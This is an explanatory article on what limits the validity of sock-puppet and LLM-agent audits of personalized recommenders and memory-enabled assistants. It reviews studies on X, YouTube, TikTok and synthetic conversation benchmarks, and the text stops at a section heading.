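# Simulated-user audits of personalized AI and AI with memory: what limits their validity

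## Simulated users, personalization and memory

In an algorithm audit, researchers study an automated system from the outside. They send it inputs, record the outputs, and infer how it treats different people. A personalized system can give two people different results for the same request, so the auditor needs users as well as inputs, and many auditors invent them. A simulated user is a script or a language model that plays the part of a user in a test. A simulated user with its own account or stored history on the system under test is called a sock puppet. Researchers have run sock puppets on social media feeds and video sites for years. They now also try them on assistants with memory, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which keep information about a user from earlier conversations and use it in later ones. It is hard to know how much an invented user can reveal about the experience of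 real ones.

### From housing tests to sock puppets

Economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the audit study in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a common later version, researchers write equivalent résumés, randomly give each one a name such as Emily or Lakisha, mail them to real employers and compare the responses. In another, hired actors known as testers apply for a job or a mortgage in person. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed using audit studies on internet platforms in *Auditing Algorithms*. One form they described, the sock-puppet audit, replaces the testers with computer programs.

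Sandvig and colleagues begin their argument with American Airlines, which owned SABRE, a reservation system that travel agents used to book flights on many carriers. The airline's staff learned that agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, so they chose sorting criteria that put American's own flights there. The company's president told Congress that this preferential display was the reason for having the system at all. In 1984 US regulators made reservation systems disclose their sorting criteria. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure would achieve as much with a modern platform, whose output depends on personal data as well as on code. With enough variables, nobody can predict the result by reading the algorithm, so somebody has to put data in and look at what comes out.

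Sock puppets let an outsider do that without the company's help. Researchers can also vary one thing at a time, for example by having two accounts behave identically but declare different ages. And they can give the accounts traits that real participants may be reluctant to discuss, such as HIV status or poverty. Sandvig and colleagues were still lukewarm about the method. They expected legal trouble, since sock puppets feed false data to the platform, and they thought paid human testers were more promising. Many later researchers used scripts anyway.

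Housing auditors tested many landlords, none of them individually important, so they could estimate how common discrimination was. An algorithm audit usually targets one company's system. Most of the variation is then among the users, whom the researcher invents in a sock-puppet audit.

### The other ways to audit

In a scraping audit, a program sends a platform repeated requests without simulating a user. A journalist at *The Atlantic* used this approach to count 76,897 film micro-genres on Netflix. Scraping suits public information but reveals little about personalization, because the system has no user to adapt to.

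Researchers can instead recruit real users, whose behavior and history are genuine, and either record what the system shows them or ask them to carry out set tasks. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) identifies three drawbacks: recruitment is expensive, researchers can study only the kinds of people who sign up, and participants have past exposures that researchers can't fully observe. If older participants see different posts from younger ones, the cause may be age itself or other differences in how the two groups behave online.

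In data donation, volunteers obtain their own records from a company and share them for research, which avoids interfering with their behavior. In the European Union, Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the right of access, entitles people to a copy of the personal data that a company holds about them, and Article 20 adds a right to receive data they provided in a machine-readable form. Data donation is closest to what Sandvig and colleagues call a noninvasive user audit, and their objections to it also apply here. Without random assignment, causes are hard to establish. The sample also has to contain enough of the people whom the system might treat badly, and those people may be the least willing to hand over records about their health or money. Donated records do avoid the errors of self-report, which Sandvig and colleagues put as high as 50% for some survey questions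 when researchers check the answers against measured behavior.

Companies can run A/B tests, which outsiders would like to run too. The platform randomly assigns real users to two versions of its system and compares the outcomes, so the test combines random assignment with real histories and real choices. In *Evaluating recommender systems*, a report for the British regulator Ofcom, Howard, Neudert and colleagues (2023) treat A/B tests as the best-known experimental method, but a demanding one that small services may be unable to afford. The company also decides whether the test happens and who sees the result, and Morosini and colleagues describe such experiments as rare.

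### How a recommender personalizes

A recommender system selects and ranks items, such as videos or posts, for each user. In *Auditing Recommender Systems*, Meßmer and Degeling (2023) describe what people often call "the algorithm" as several systems working together. When someone uploads a video to TikTok, one system scans it for offensive or illegal material. TikTok then shows it to a small number of people, because a ranking system has no data on how viewers respond until somebody has watched it. After these viewers react, another system estimates whether the video suits a particular user. YouTube has separate recommenders for its homepage, search results, autoplay and other features, so findings from an audit of one may not apply to the others.

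Personalized feeds are based on users' behavior, and the company decides how much each kind of behavior counts. After Facebook added emoji reactions in 2016, it gave them five times the weight of a like. Critics blamed the change for spreading misinformation and violent content, and Facebook eventually reversed it. A sock puppet that only pressed "like" would have missed most of this effect. Each reaction also changes what the system shows next, which changes the next reaction. Because of this feedback loop, an auditor who chooses a puppet's habits also partly determines its feed.

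### How an assistant personalizes

An assistant has the user's own words to work with. In late 2026 the main products personalize in five ways:

- Custom instructions are standing directions that the user writes.
- Saved memories are separate facts that the user asks the assistant to keep, or that the system stores unprompted. One of the examples in Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* is "Remember that I don't own a car."
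- Retrieval of past chats is a search through old conversations for passages that bear on the current one.
- A memory profile is a short summary of the user that the system writes and places in the model's input.
- Connected apps open other records, such as email, to the assistant.

The products divide this work differently, and the names change often.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
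| Stored facts | Saved memories, now the older of two systems | Topics, kept as short editable files | Saved info |
| Past chats | Used when relevant | Searchable on paid plans | Used when relevant; the feature is now called "memory" |
| Overview for the user | Memory summary | List of topics | Memory summary |
| Material from outside the chat | Library files, apps such as Gmail | Tasks in Cowork, Anthropic's work agent | Gmail, Photos, Search, YouTube |
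| Chat that adds nothing to memory | Temporary chat | Incognito chat | Temporary chat |

OpenAI divides the history of ChatGPT's memory into three stages: saved memories in 2024, a background process called "dreaming" added in 2025, and a new version of that process in 2026. Dreaming builds memories from chat history without the user asking it to. Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*, reported that the new version went first to paying users in the United States in June, with free users to follow. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary that users see may omit details that still affect answers, and the list of sources that sometimes appears under a reply may be incomplete, so an auditor cannot rely on either to establish what information the model had.

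Claude used to condense a user's chats into a summary every 24 hours, but for most users it now saves topics during the conversation, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* states that, by default, Claude does not store health, race, religion, politics or gender identity in memory unless the user opts in. Discrimination audits usually vary these traits, so a researcher who planted them in a puppet's earlier chats and found no effect on later answers might have shown only that the default works. According to the same page, exports include all memory data, so volunteers who donate their data can share what the system stored as well as the conversations themselves.

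Gemini can draw on the most data from outside the chat. With permission, it can use a person's mail, photos, searches and YouTube viewing, so a convincing sock puppet might need years of invented activity in all of them. As of July 2026, Google's *Personal Intelligence* excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria. In November Google added a memory summary that sorts what Gemini has stored into categories such as work and relationships. Google officially limited it to adult subscribers in the United States, but Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, found it working on a free account abroad. Two sock puppets with identical scripts can therefore have access to different features, and auditors may not be able to tell which from Google's published limits.

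Google's *Make the switch* describes a tool that lets users import their whole chat history from another assistant into Gemini as a single file. A researcher might be able to use it to give a new account a long history in minutes, but Gemini may not handle imported history the same way as history built up on the account.

### A notation for the problem

Morosini and colleagues formalize personalization in a way that fits recommenders directly and assistants with small adjustments. Let *S* be the signals about a user that the system can see or confidently infer, such as a declared age. Let *H* be the history so far: everything the system has shown the user and everything the user did in response. The system, *A*, turns these into a probability distribution over outputs, and the user sees one output *Z* drawn from it. The user's behavior policy, π, is the rule that turns an output into an action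 *B*, again with some randomness. At step *t*:

*Z*ₜ ~ *A*(*S*, *H*ₜ₋₁)

*B*ₜ ~ π(*Z*ₜ)

The pair (*Z*ₜ, *B*ₜ) joins the history, and the cycle repeats. For an assistant, *Z* is a reply and *B* is the user's next message. Custom instructions belong in *S*, while past chats, the contents of connected apps and the message that opens a conversation belong in *H*. Saved memories and memory profiles are condensed versions of *H*. An assistant rarely has its whole history in context, so two very different histories can leave the same few lines in memory and lead to the same answers. Mistakes in an invented history can therefore range from harmless to very harmful.

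The known weaknesses of sock-puppet audits fit this scheme. If a puppet's history is artificial, *H* is wrong, and the auditor measures how the system treats a past that no person has. If the puppet responds unrealistically to what the system offers, π is wrong, and the error spreads because every action enters the next *H*. Even a puppet that starts from a real person's records will drift away from that person if its choices are wrong. Detection can undermine an audit even when *H* and π are right, because a system that has identified the tester may apply a different rule, *A*′. The auditor then accurately records *A*′ instead of *A*.

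The notation also makes clear what a sock puppet does well. Let *Y* be an outcome of interest, say the share of toxic posts in a feed. Hold π fixed, give one account the signal *s*₁ and another the signal *s*₀, and compare the averages:

Δ = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*₁, π] − E[*Y* | *S* = *s*₀, π]

Morosini and colleagues call this the policy-conditional signal response. They object that earlier audits let π change along with *S*. A script for a "conservative user" typically follows conservative accounts and also clicks on conservative posts, so the result mixes the platform's responses to who the user is and to what the user does. To separate the two, the team ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days starting at the November 2024 US election. A language model chose each account's actions according to one of 14 personas. The 80 accounts within a persona had the same instructions, and the researchers randomly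 assigned each one to a baseline or to a changed age, gender or location.

The changed signals made little difference on average across all personas. The effects within individual personas varied in size and direction, and statistical tests rejected the hypothesis that they were all the same. Results for any single persona are less certain, because only about twice as many of these effects were statistically significant as chance alone would produce.

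This result matters for the method. Morosini and colleagues argue that any bias in the language model's behavior cancels out because both sides of the comparison share it. That keeps the bias out of the comparison for the π they used. But if the platform's response depends on the persona, it also depends on π, so an estimate made with an unrealistic π can be sound for the simulated user without applying to any real one.

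### Kinds of validity

Internal validity is the degree to which the factor researchers varied caused the difference they measured. Comparing two résumés that differ only in the name has high internal validity, while comparing two hired actors of different races has less, because the actors also differ in other ways. External validity is the degree to which a result carries over to other people, systems and times. The experiment on X took place just after a presidential election, so its findings might not hold on TikTok or in a politically quieter year.

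Ecological validity is the degree to which a result holds in ordinary use. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, asked 800 people to paste prepared questions into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts. The accounts and any information the systems had stored about their owners were real, but many of those people would never have asked the questions themselves.

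Wang and colleagues call this a field evaluation. They compared it with offline evaluation, which puts each question to a model with no stored user context, usually through the developer interface (API). When they asked for company recommendations, Tesla appeared in 93% of offline answers and 35% of field answers. Personalization may not explain the whole gap, because the consumer apps may differ from the API in ways other than memory. Both figures are still valid, since the offline figure measures how a model responds with no information about the user, and the field figure measures what a group of actual account holders received.

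An audit with simulated users can measure how a system responds to a specified user, which is the expected outcome for one chosen *S*, one starting *H* and one π. The average outcome for real users is taken over all the combinations of *S*, *H* and π in the population, weighted by how common each one is. Simulated users don't provide those weights, so adding more of them does not help estimate the average unless somebody knows how the real combinations are distributed.

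The right measure depends on the claim being tested. If a company denies ever recommending self-harm videos to a teenager in distress, one simulated user may be enough to refute it, provided that a real teenager could have that user's history and make the same choices. A regulator who wants to know how many teenagers see such videos needs something closer to the "violative view rate" that Howard, Neudert and colleagues describe, which is the share of all views on a platform that go to content breaking its rules. The platform can compute this rate from its logs, but an outside auditor can't compute it from a set of invented accounts.

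## Artificial histories and scripted choices in recommender audits

Auditors who build a sock puppet have to decide how many accounts it follows, how long it scrolls and what it clicks. Platforms rarely publish these figures for real users, so auditors have often guessed. A wrong guess can change the size of a finding and sometimes its direction.

### Friends and session length

*Auditing the audits* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2024) tested some of these guesses. The researchers used their own simulated Twitter, where they could learn the correct answer, as an auditor of the real Twitter cannot. They ran an audit with realistic accounts, ran it again with typical sock puppets, and compared the results.

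A browser extension recorded more than 16.7 million tweets that appeared on volunteers' screens, along with the volunteers' likes and retweets. The researchers trained a model on these records to predict whether a given user would engage with a given tweet. They then took 6,363 accounts active in French political discussion, collected tweets from the people those accounts followed, and simulated one visit a day for 15 days. Each visit produced two timelines from the same recent tweets, one with the newest tweets first and the other with the highest predicted engagement first. Twitter auditors commonly treat the difference between two such timelines as the effect of the algorithm.

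In one earlier audit, the puppets followed 55 to 59 accounts each, while three-quarters of Twitter users followed more than 150 and a third followed over a thousand. Session length was just as arbitrary. Earlier auditors collected at least 15 tweets per session, or exactly 50, while the volunteers' sessions varied widely around a median of 30. The table gives the median age of the tweets in each timeline, in minutes.

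| Simulated accounts | Newest first | Ranked by engagement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following 10 to 100 people | 166 | 287 | 121 |
| Following as many people as real users do | 47 | 271 | 224 |
| Realistic following, 10 tweets per session | 25 | 269 | 244 |
| Realistic following, 50 tweets per session | 67 | 271 | 204 |

Accounts that follow too few people show only about half of the realistic difference between the ranked and newest-first timelines. The ranked timeline hardly changes from row to row, so nearly all of the error comes from the newest-first timeline, which shows older posts when there are few new ones. An auditor could measure the algorithm's output almost perfectly and still get its effect wrong, because the accounts the puppet follows distort the baseline.

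Short sessions bias the result in the opposite direction. A puppet that read only the top ten tweets would find that engagement ranking cut author diversity by 40%, compared with 30% for sessions of realistic length. An audit with few friends and short sessions therefore contains two opposing errors, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

An audit's results also depend on which users it simulates. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti separated their simulated users by political leaning, they found that engagement ranking mostly favored politicians whom each user already agreed with. Compared with the newest-first timeline, it showed far-left users 42% more tweets from communist members of the French parliament and 31% fewer from centrist ones. It also showed them more tweets from some far-right politicians, apparently because both groups were strongly anti-elite. Averaged over all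 the simulated users, the same ranking looks biased toward the far right, because it showed tweets by far-right members 70% more often. The unit of counting could also reverse a result. About 10% fewer far-left users saw any tweet from the far-left party LFI in the ranked timeline, yet total views of that party's tweets rose by 34%.

Nobody could use these percentages to correct an audit of X, because the simulated ranking was not Twitter's, included no posts from strangers, and treated each visit as independent, so a like on one day had no effect on the next day's timeline. The distortions in the table come only from the puppets' settings, and on a real platform the puppets' choices would add to them.

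### Following every recommendation

A puppet can behave in ways that few people do. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, had puppets watch 40 videos on a single topic, such as the alt-right, and then try to remove the resulting recommendations. Pressing "Not interested" on recommended videos worked best, removing 88% of the unwanted recommendations from the homepage on average. But 44% of the 300 American adult YouTube users they surveyed did not know the button existed. The experiment measured the button's effect for someone who has watched almost nothing outside one topic and presses it at every opportunity. It might work better or worse for a person with years of mixed viewing.

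Many YouTube audits have used a simpler rule of watching whatever the system recommends. They found that the recommendations became more partisan or conspiratorial. Studies of real viewing records found that people mostly reached extreme videos in other ways, such as links from other websites. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) ask why, if the algorithm favors extreme content, it isn't driving people to watch it.

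Part of the answer is arithmetic. Suppose that a fraction *p* of the recommended items is extreme, and that a user is *w* times as likely to pick an extreme item as any other item. The extreme share of what the user watches is then

*pw* / (*pw* + 1 − *p*)

A blind bot picks at random, so *w* = 1, and if 10% of recommendations are extreme, 10% of its viewing is too. Given the same list, a user who is one-tenth as likely to pick an extreme item as a non-extreme one watches about 1% extreme content, and a user who is nine times as likely watches 50%. The bot's viewing therefore reflects what the list contains but not what either user watches. If 99 users in 100 are like the first and one is like the second, extreme items make up about 1.6% of viewing on average, and that one user accounts for nearly a third of all extreme viewing.

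The list also changes, because the system learns from what users pick. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues modeled this feedback loop with 600 users, spread from left to right, and 600 items in five topics from Far Left to Far Right. The Far Left and Far Right topics have the fewest items and appeal strongly only to users at the ends of the range. The recommender has no information about politics. It finds the ten users whose past choices most resemble the current user's and recommends 20 items based on what those ten consumed. The researchers first had everyone choose according to their preferences, to give the system a record to learn from. They then added new users with one item in their history.

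When the new users pick at random, extreme topics take up a growing share of the recommendations wherever the users start. For users who start with a Far Right item, the Far Right share rises from about 13% at the first step to 17% at the twentieth. When the new users follow their preferences, those who start in the center rarely receive extreme items. On average, no group consumes more extreme content than it would if it chose from the whole catalog without a recommender. By the researchers' definition, the system reduces extreme consumption, although an auditor whose bots pick at random would report a drift toward the extremes.

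The pattern in the model depends on how few people want the videos, not on whether they are political, so videos on Japanese carpentry might show it too. The researchers used a single set of parameters and compare their model to an existence proof. It shows that the two groups of findings can be consistent, but not whether YouTube actually works this way. The model also keeps preferences fixed, so it doesn't test critics' fear that recommendations radicalize people by changing their tastes.

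### Replaying a real person's history

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, took the question to YouTube itself. Their bots copy a real person for a while and then start to follow a rule:

1. The researchers obtained viewing records from a panel of 87,988 Americans, covering October 2021 to December 2022. They chose 125 "focal" users and took a run of 120 videos from each one's history. Thirty-two watched almost only centrist news. The other 93 belonged to a far-right group that made up only about 1% of all histories, so the researchers deliberately oversampled it.
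2. For each focal user, four bots with their own Google accounts watched the first 60 videos in the original order. At the end of this phase, all four had given YouTube the same evidence about their tastes.
3. One bot, the control, went on to watch the next 60 videos in the real history. The other three each followed a rule for 60 videos. One always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the first 30 sidebar videos, and one picked at random from the first 15 videos on the homepage.
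4. The researchers gave each video a partisan score based on its channel, with higher scores further to the right, and subtracted the score of each rule-following bot from that of the control.

They ran the experiment about 2.6 times per focal user, because YouTube's recommendations vary even between identical accounts.

The rule-following bots watched less partisan content than the control. In a regression that adjusted for what the person had watched in the first 60 videos, the baseline gap was 0.029 for the top sidebar video, 0.016 for random sidebar videos and 0.047 for the homepage. The scores have a standard deviation of 0.08, so these gaps are about 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6 standard deviations. Each far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 or 0.003, so twenty would add at least half a standard deviation. The gap was largest for the heaviest consumers, but it did not grow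 as the bots watched more videos. A further experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results.

The researchers also measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations change when a user's viewing does. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right consumer's history and then switched to a centrist's. After roughly 30 centrist videos, the sidebar recommendations looked like those of somebody who had never watched far-right content. This took no longer when the far-right history was 120 videos long. The homepage changed more slowly, with a few far-right videos still appearing after 90 centrist ones, and a longer far-right history delayed the change. A short invented history may therefore be enough for an audit of the sidebar alone, but probably not for an audit of the homepage.

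Using real histories makes the interaction history, *H*, much less artificial, but it does not give the control bot a behavior policy. The bot replays choices that somebody made in 2021 or 2022 in response to the recommendations of that time, whatever YouTube recommends in 2023. It cannot click on a video in the new sidebar, even if the real person would have. The recorded choices also reflect YouTube's earlier influence, since some were presumably clicks on recommendations. Hosseinmardi and colleagues call the gap between the control and a rule-following bot "user preference", which overstates what the gap measures.

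In the earlier example, a user who is nine times as likely to pick an extreme item watches 50% extreme content from a list with 10%. A blind bot watches 10%, and the 40-point gap would count as the effect of preference in the experiment. But if this user would otherwise be choosing from a catalog in which only 2% of items are extreme, the same preference would lead to about 16% extreme viewing without recommendations. In this invented case, the recommender has tripled the user's extreme viewing, yet the comparison with the bot makes it look like a moderating influence.

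The experiment had no condition in which people used YouTube without recommendations, so it can't exclude such a case. The viewing records make it less likely, because they suggest that people mostly find extreme videos elsewhere. The experiment does provide good evidence against a simpler fear, that YouTube in 2023 was leading passive viewers of partisan videos to more partisan ones than they already watched. However, the histories came only from desktop computers, and the bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days. YouTube had also changed its algorithm in 2019 to reduce the viewing of borderline content, so earlier audits may have been accurate about the system they tested.

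### Language models as users

Because a recording can't react to new recommendations and a script reacts crudely, some auditors now use language models instead, although the model may control less of an account's behavior than one would expect. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, ran 68 accounts with GPT-4.1. The model classified each video's topic and stance from its description and a transcript of its audio. Under a fixed rule, the account then watched, liked and bookmarked every video that matched its assigned interest and skipped everything else.

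The model classified topics with 95% to 98% accuracy, but this doesn't show that a person interested in vaccines would like and bookmark every video that shares their opinion. The likes may also not have reached the recommender. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that likes and follows made through TikTok's website were often missing from the platform's records, and Pecher and colleagues also used the website. In their audit, recommendations on US politics drifted toward left-leaning videos, whereas several earlier audits had found that TikTok favored right-leaning ones. Pecher and colleagues suggest that political events may explain the result, but the different behavior of the puppets could also explain it.

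Su, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AuditAgent*, automate more of the user. Their agents learn to search, scroll and click by imitating an auditor's demonstration, so a change in page layout should not break them as it would a script. A language model plays a person with particular interests, which the system keeps in long-term memory. The agent first searches for its topics and likes or skips what it finds, and then browses the homepage while the system records the recommendations. Let *N*₁ and *N*₂ be the numbers of recommended items on those topics before and after the agent has consumed them, and *M* the total number of items. The system reports a filter bubble if

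(*N*₂ − *N*₁) / *M*

exceeds a threshold. Su and colleagues report no audit results and no comparison with real users, so the "human-like" behavior they describe is so far a design goal. Their measure also depends heavily on the puppet. An agent that watches little except its assigned topics should raise *N*₂ on almost any recommender that personalizes at all. Somebody would have to look at real users' feeds to decide how large a rise counts as a bubble.

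In the X audit, Morosini and colleagues let GPT-4o choose each account's actions. The personas combined census demographics with political types defined by the Pew Research Center. The model first chose whom to follow from X's suggestions. Each account then browsed eight times a day for about ten minutes, dividing its sessions equally between the algorithmic For You feed and the chronological Following feed. The model could like each post, follow its author, open the replies or ignore it. Because of verification failures, only 826 of the planned 1,120 accounts ran, and the median account was active for 12 days.

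Toxic posts were 39% more common in the For You feed than in the Following feed, polarizing posts 32% and right-leaning posts 23%. Left-leaning posts showed no significant difference. The figure for toxic posts is an average across personas. Left-leaning personas saw an 80% increase, while right-leaning ones saw no significant change.

The puppets may have caused some of this. They opened the replies on 57% of posts and liked 6%, while the volunteers in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data liked about 0.5% of the tweets they saw. The comparison is rough because those volunteers were self-selected and used an earlier version of the platform, but a tenfold difference is hard to dismiss. The prompt also required the model to react to at least one post in five so that the algorithm had data to learn from. If X's algorithm treats opening a reply thread as a sign of interest, it would have recorded interest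 in more than half of the posts these accounts saw.

In the paper's data, the For You feed already contained 38% more toxic posts than the Following feed on each account's first day, when the account had little history. The agents' later behavior therefore can't explain much of the overall toxic result. The excess of polarizing posts, however, fell from 48% on the first day to 33% over the first week and then stayed about the same, probably because the algorithm was adjusting to what the accounts did.

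The baseline may also be a problem. The Following feed depends on which accounts an agent follows, and here the model chose almost all of them at the start from X's suggestions. In more than 240,000 interactions with posts, the agents followed only 13 more authors. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's simulation shows how much an unrealistic set of friends can distort a chronological feed.

### When the model's biases cancel

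Morosini and colleagues accept that the model's tendencies may affect these levels of amplification. They make the stronger claim that the model's bias cancels out in comparisons between accounts with the same persona. This is correct if the bias is additive, but that is a strong assumption.

Write Δ(π) for the policy-conditional signal response under policy π, the difference in the average outcome *Y* between signals *s*₁ and *s*₀. Let π be the language model's policy and π′ the policy of a real person whom it is meant to represent. Let *b*(*s*) be the error in the average outcome that results from using the model instead of the person when the profile shows signal *s*:

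*b*(*s*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*, π] − E[*Y* | *S* = *s*, π′]

Subtracting *b*(*s*₀) from *b*(*s*₁) and rearranging gives

Δ(π) = Δ(π′) + *b*(*s*₁) − *b*(*s*₀)

The bias disappears only if the error is the same for both profiles. Suppose toxic posts make up 3% of every feed, plus 5 percentage points multiplied by the share of toxic posts the account engages with, plus 1 point if the profile is older. A real person engages with 10% of toxic posts and the model with 60%. The person's feed is then 3.5% toxic with a young profile and 4.5% with an old one, and the model's feed is 6% and 7%. The difference is 1 point in both cases, as Morosini and colleagues would predict.

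Now suppose the platform uses age to decide how strongly to respond to engagement, so that full engagement adds 5 points for a young profile and 10 for an old one. The person's feeds are 3.5% toxic with the young profile and 4% with the old one, while the model's are 6% and 9%. The true difference for the person is half a point, but the audit reports 3 points. The estimate is six times too large even though the accounts within each comparison have exactly the same policy. In other cases, the sign could also change.

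The results on X give some reason to expect profile and behavior to interact. If their effects were separate, the same change of profile should have had roughly the same effect for every persona, but the estimates differed between personas. This is only suggestive, because the changes themselves also differed. One persona's declared age went from 30–49 to over 65, another's from 18–29 to 30–49, and one persona's change of location stayed within California. The formal tests, as the results section describes them, rejected the hypothesis that all the effects were zero, which does not show that the effects differed from one another.

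Research that uses language models as participants in social-science experiments also gives little reason to think that biases cancel by default. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison with 156 published studies in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. Depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant with people. One possible cause is that the treatment changes what sort of person the model simulates. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) shows mathematically that if a model plays a somewhat different sort of person in each condition, the measured effect combines the effect of the treatment with the effect of the difference between those people.

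The X audit largely avoids this problem. The model's prompt contained the persona's original age, gender and location in every condition, never the altered profile. The model also judged each post in a separate call, without access to its earlier actions, so the persona could not drift. The accounts reacted to between 62.5% and 63.7% of posts in all four conditions, as expected from a fixed policy. This design, together with random assignment, gives the comparison high internal validity. If accounts with the same persona and different declared ages receive reliably different feeds, X is responding to the declared age, either directly or in the way it responds to the account's behavior. That may be enough for a regulator who wants to know whether X ever treats two profiles differently.

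The audit is much less informative about how large the difference is for real people. A person who has just seen four similar posts may be bored by the fifth, while the model reacts to it as if it were the first. All the accounts were new, and a recommender may rely more on age and location when it has little other data. The design also pairs an older profile with a younger persona's behavior, which is necessary to isolate the signal but unusual among real users. Real older users differ from younger ones in both profile and behavior, and the combined difference in their feeds could be larger or smaller than the audit's estimate, or in the opposite direction.

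It is also unclear how much a persona changes an agent's behavior. Li, Han and Zhang (2026), in *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*, studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The agents' persona descriptions did not help predict which forums they would join next, and recommending the most popular forums worked better than one standard method that learns each user's tastes. Those agents were not audit puppets, and nobody had to give them preferences about content, so the result may not apply to a detailed political persona. Still, an auditor should check that different personas lead to different behavior before treating them as different kinds of user.

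Training on real behavior can make simulated users more plausible. According to *AlignUSER* (2026), real shoppers viewed 5.3 pages per session. Agent4Rec, an earlier language-model shopper, viewed 4.0, and its purchase rate differed from theirs by 12 percentage points. AlignUSER's best version viewed 5.1 pages and cut that difference to 2 points. Better averages would have helped with the excessive liking on X, but they would not establish that the errors cancel out, which depends on how the errors vary between profiles. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes the same distinction for simulated experiments, where responses can look realistic in each group while the difference between the groups is wrong.

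## What assistants store from real and synthetic conversations

An invented user history is a record of views and clicks when researchers test a recommender, but a set of conversations when they test an assistant with memory. The assistant extracts facts about the user from these conversations, stores and updates them, selects the ones that seem relevant to a new prompt, and uses them in its reply. An invented history can make the test results misleading at any of these steps, and how it does so depends largely on how researchers write it.

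### How researchers invent a history

Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Know Me, Respond to Me*, built PersonaMem, a test of how well a model keeps track of a user over many conversations. GPT-4o did most of the writing:

1. The researchers drew 20 personas, each one to three sentences long, from a collection called PersonaHub. They added demographic details and a timeline of events such as education and career moves.
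2. For each of 15 topics, including therapy, travel and food, they generated a separate history of dated events, preferences, changes of preference and the reasons for those changes.
3. They cut the timelines into segments and had GPT-4o expand each one into a conversation of 15 to 30 turns. Before writing a turn, the model had to cite the event behind it. Afterwards it looked for events it had missed.
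4. They joined 10, 20 or 60 of these sessions into one history of up to about a million tokens (words or parts of words). This produced more than 180 histories.

The model under test then picks the best of four replies to a new message. If a user has given up Italian food because of a gluten allergy and later mentions visiting an Italian restaurant, the right reply takes the allergy into account.

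Jiang and colleagues kept irrelevant content to a minimum, adding only a few short exchanges about general knowledge or programming. Only sessions on the same topic had to follow one another, so sessions on different topics could go in almost any order. This kept the cost to about $2 per persona and topic, but it probably means that an event in one part of the person's life rarely affects another. Human reviewers checked whether the answers suited the invented person, not whether a real person would have had these conversations. They approved at least 90% of a sample of 90 questions and answers on every criterion.

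More recent histories contain more noise, but the noise is also scripted. *Compare Before You Pack* (November 2026), a paper on retrieving evidence from long conversations, prompts a DeepSeek model to write 32 dated sessions with four storylines and an explicit change of circumstances in the third quarter. The prompt requires small talk and rejected plans as distractions, and long turns that hide one or two facts among tips and boilerplate.

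### Extracting facts about the user

A model that writes a conversation from a list of facts tends to state the facts openly. *LifeBench* (2026) criticizes earlier benchmarks for assuming that users state their information explicitly and fully in chats. If a simulated user says "I'm a vegetarian," the audit reveals little about what an assistant would store about someone who has only asked for recipes without meat.

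*AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models find facts about users in 2,500 real dialogues from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4.1-mini found 55% of the facts users stated directly and 0.3% of those they only implied. DeepSeek-v3.2, a stronger model, found 54% and 47%. Both models are old, and the stronger one's small gap suggests that current models may have fewer problems with implied facts. The benchmark included only users with at least one implied fact, so such facts may be rarer in ordinary use.

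*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) offers the most direct comparison of real and invented conversations. Its dataset has 50 real users and 550 conversations. For comparison, the study added 30 invented users, ten each from the benchmarks CUPID, PrefEval and PersonaLens. An open model, Llama-3.3-70B, extracted "attributes", or stable statements such as "user is a Java developer", from both kinds of conversation. Three paid annotators then judged whether each of 1,983 attributes made sense given the conversation. For the real conversations, these judgments cover 47 WildChat users.

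They found an additional 22% of the attributes from real conversations problematic, meaning uncertain or wrong. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 sort 1,225 doubtful attributes by type of error:

| Error | Share | Example or description |
|---|---|---|
| Overgeneralization | 53.9% | One translation request becomes "is learning French" |
| Missing evidence | 20.3% | Nothing in the visible excerpt supports the statement |
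| Task mistaken for biography | 16.1% | A fictional cover letter becomes "has five years of marketing experience" |
| Not a lasting trait | 6.0% | The statement describes only the immediate task |
| Other | 3.7% | |

About 29% of these attributes came from the invented conversations, so the percentages do not describe real users alone.

Synthetic histories give a system few chances to make mistakes like the one with the cover letter. In PersonaMem, what the user says about their life comes from the persona's timeline, so a system that treated every sentence beginning with "I" as a fact about the user would do well. People who use an assistant for work also write in the first person as job applicants, fictional characters and their own customers.

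The size of the 22% gap is uncertain because agreement between annotators was low. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.314. Random disagreement would tend to blur a difference between the two kinds of conversation, so it casts more doubt on the gap's exact size than on its existence. The extractor was also not a commercial product's memory system. When Zhang and colleagues used a small classifier to flag unsupported attributes for revision, acceptance rose from 58% to above 90% in a trial with 250 attributes, so a company that runs a similar check may store far fewer errors.

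### Storing and updating

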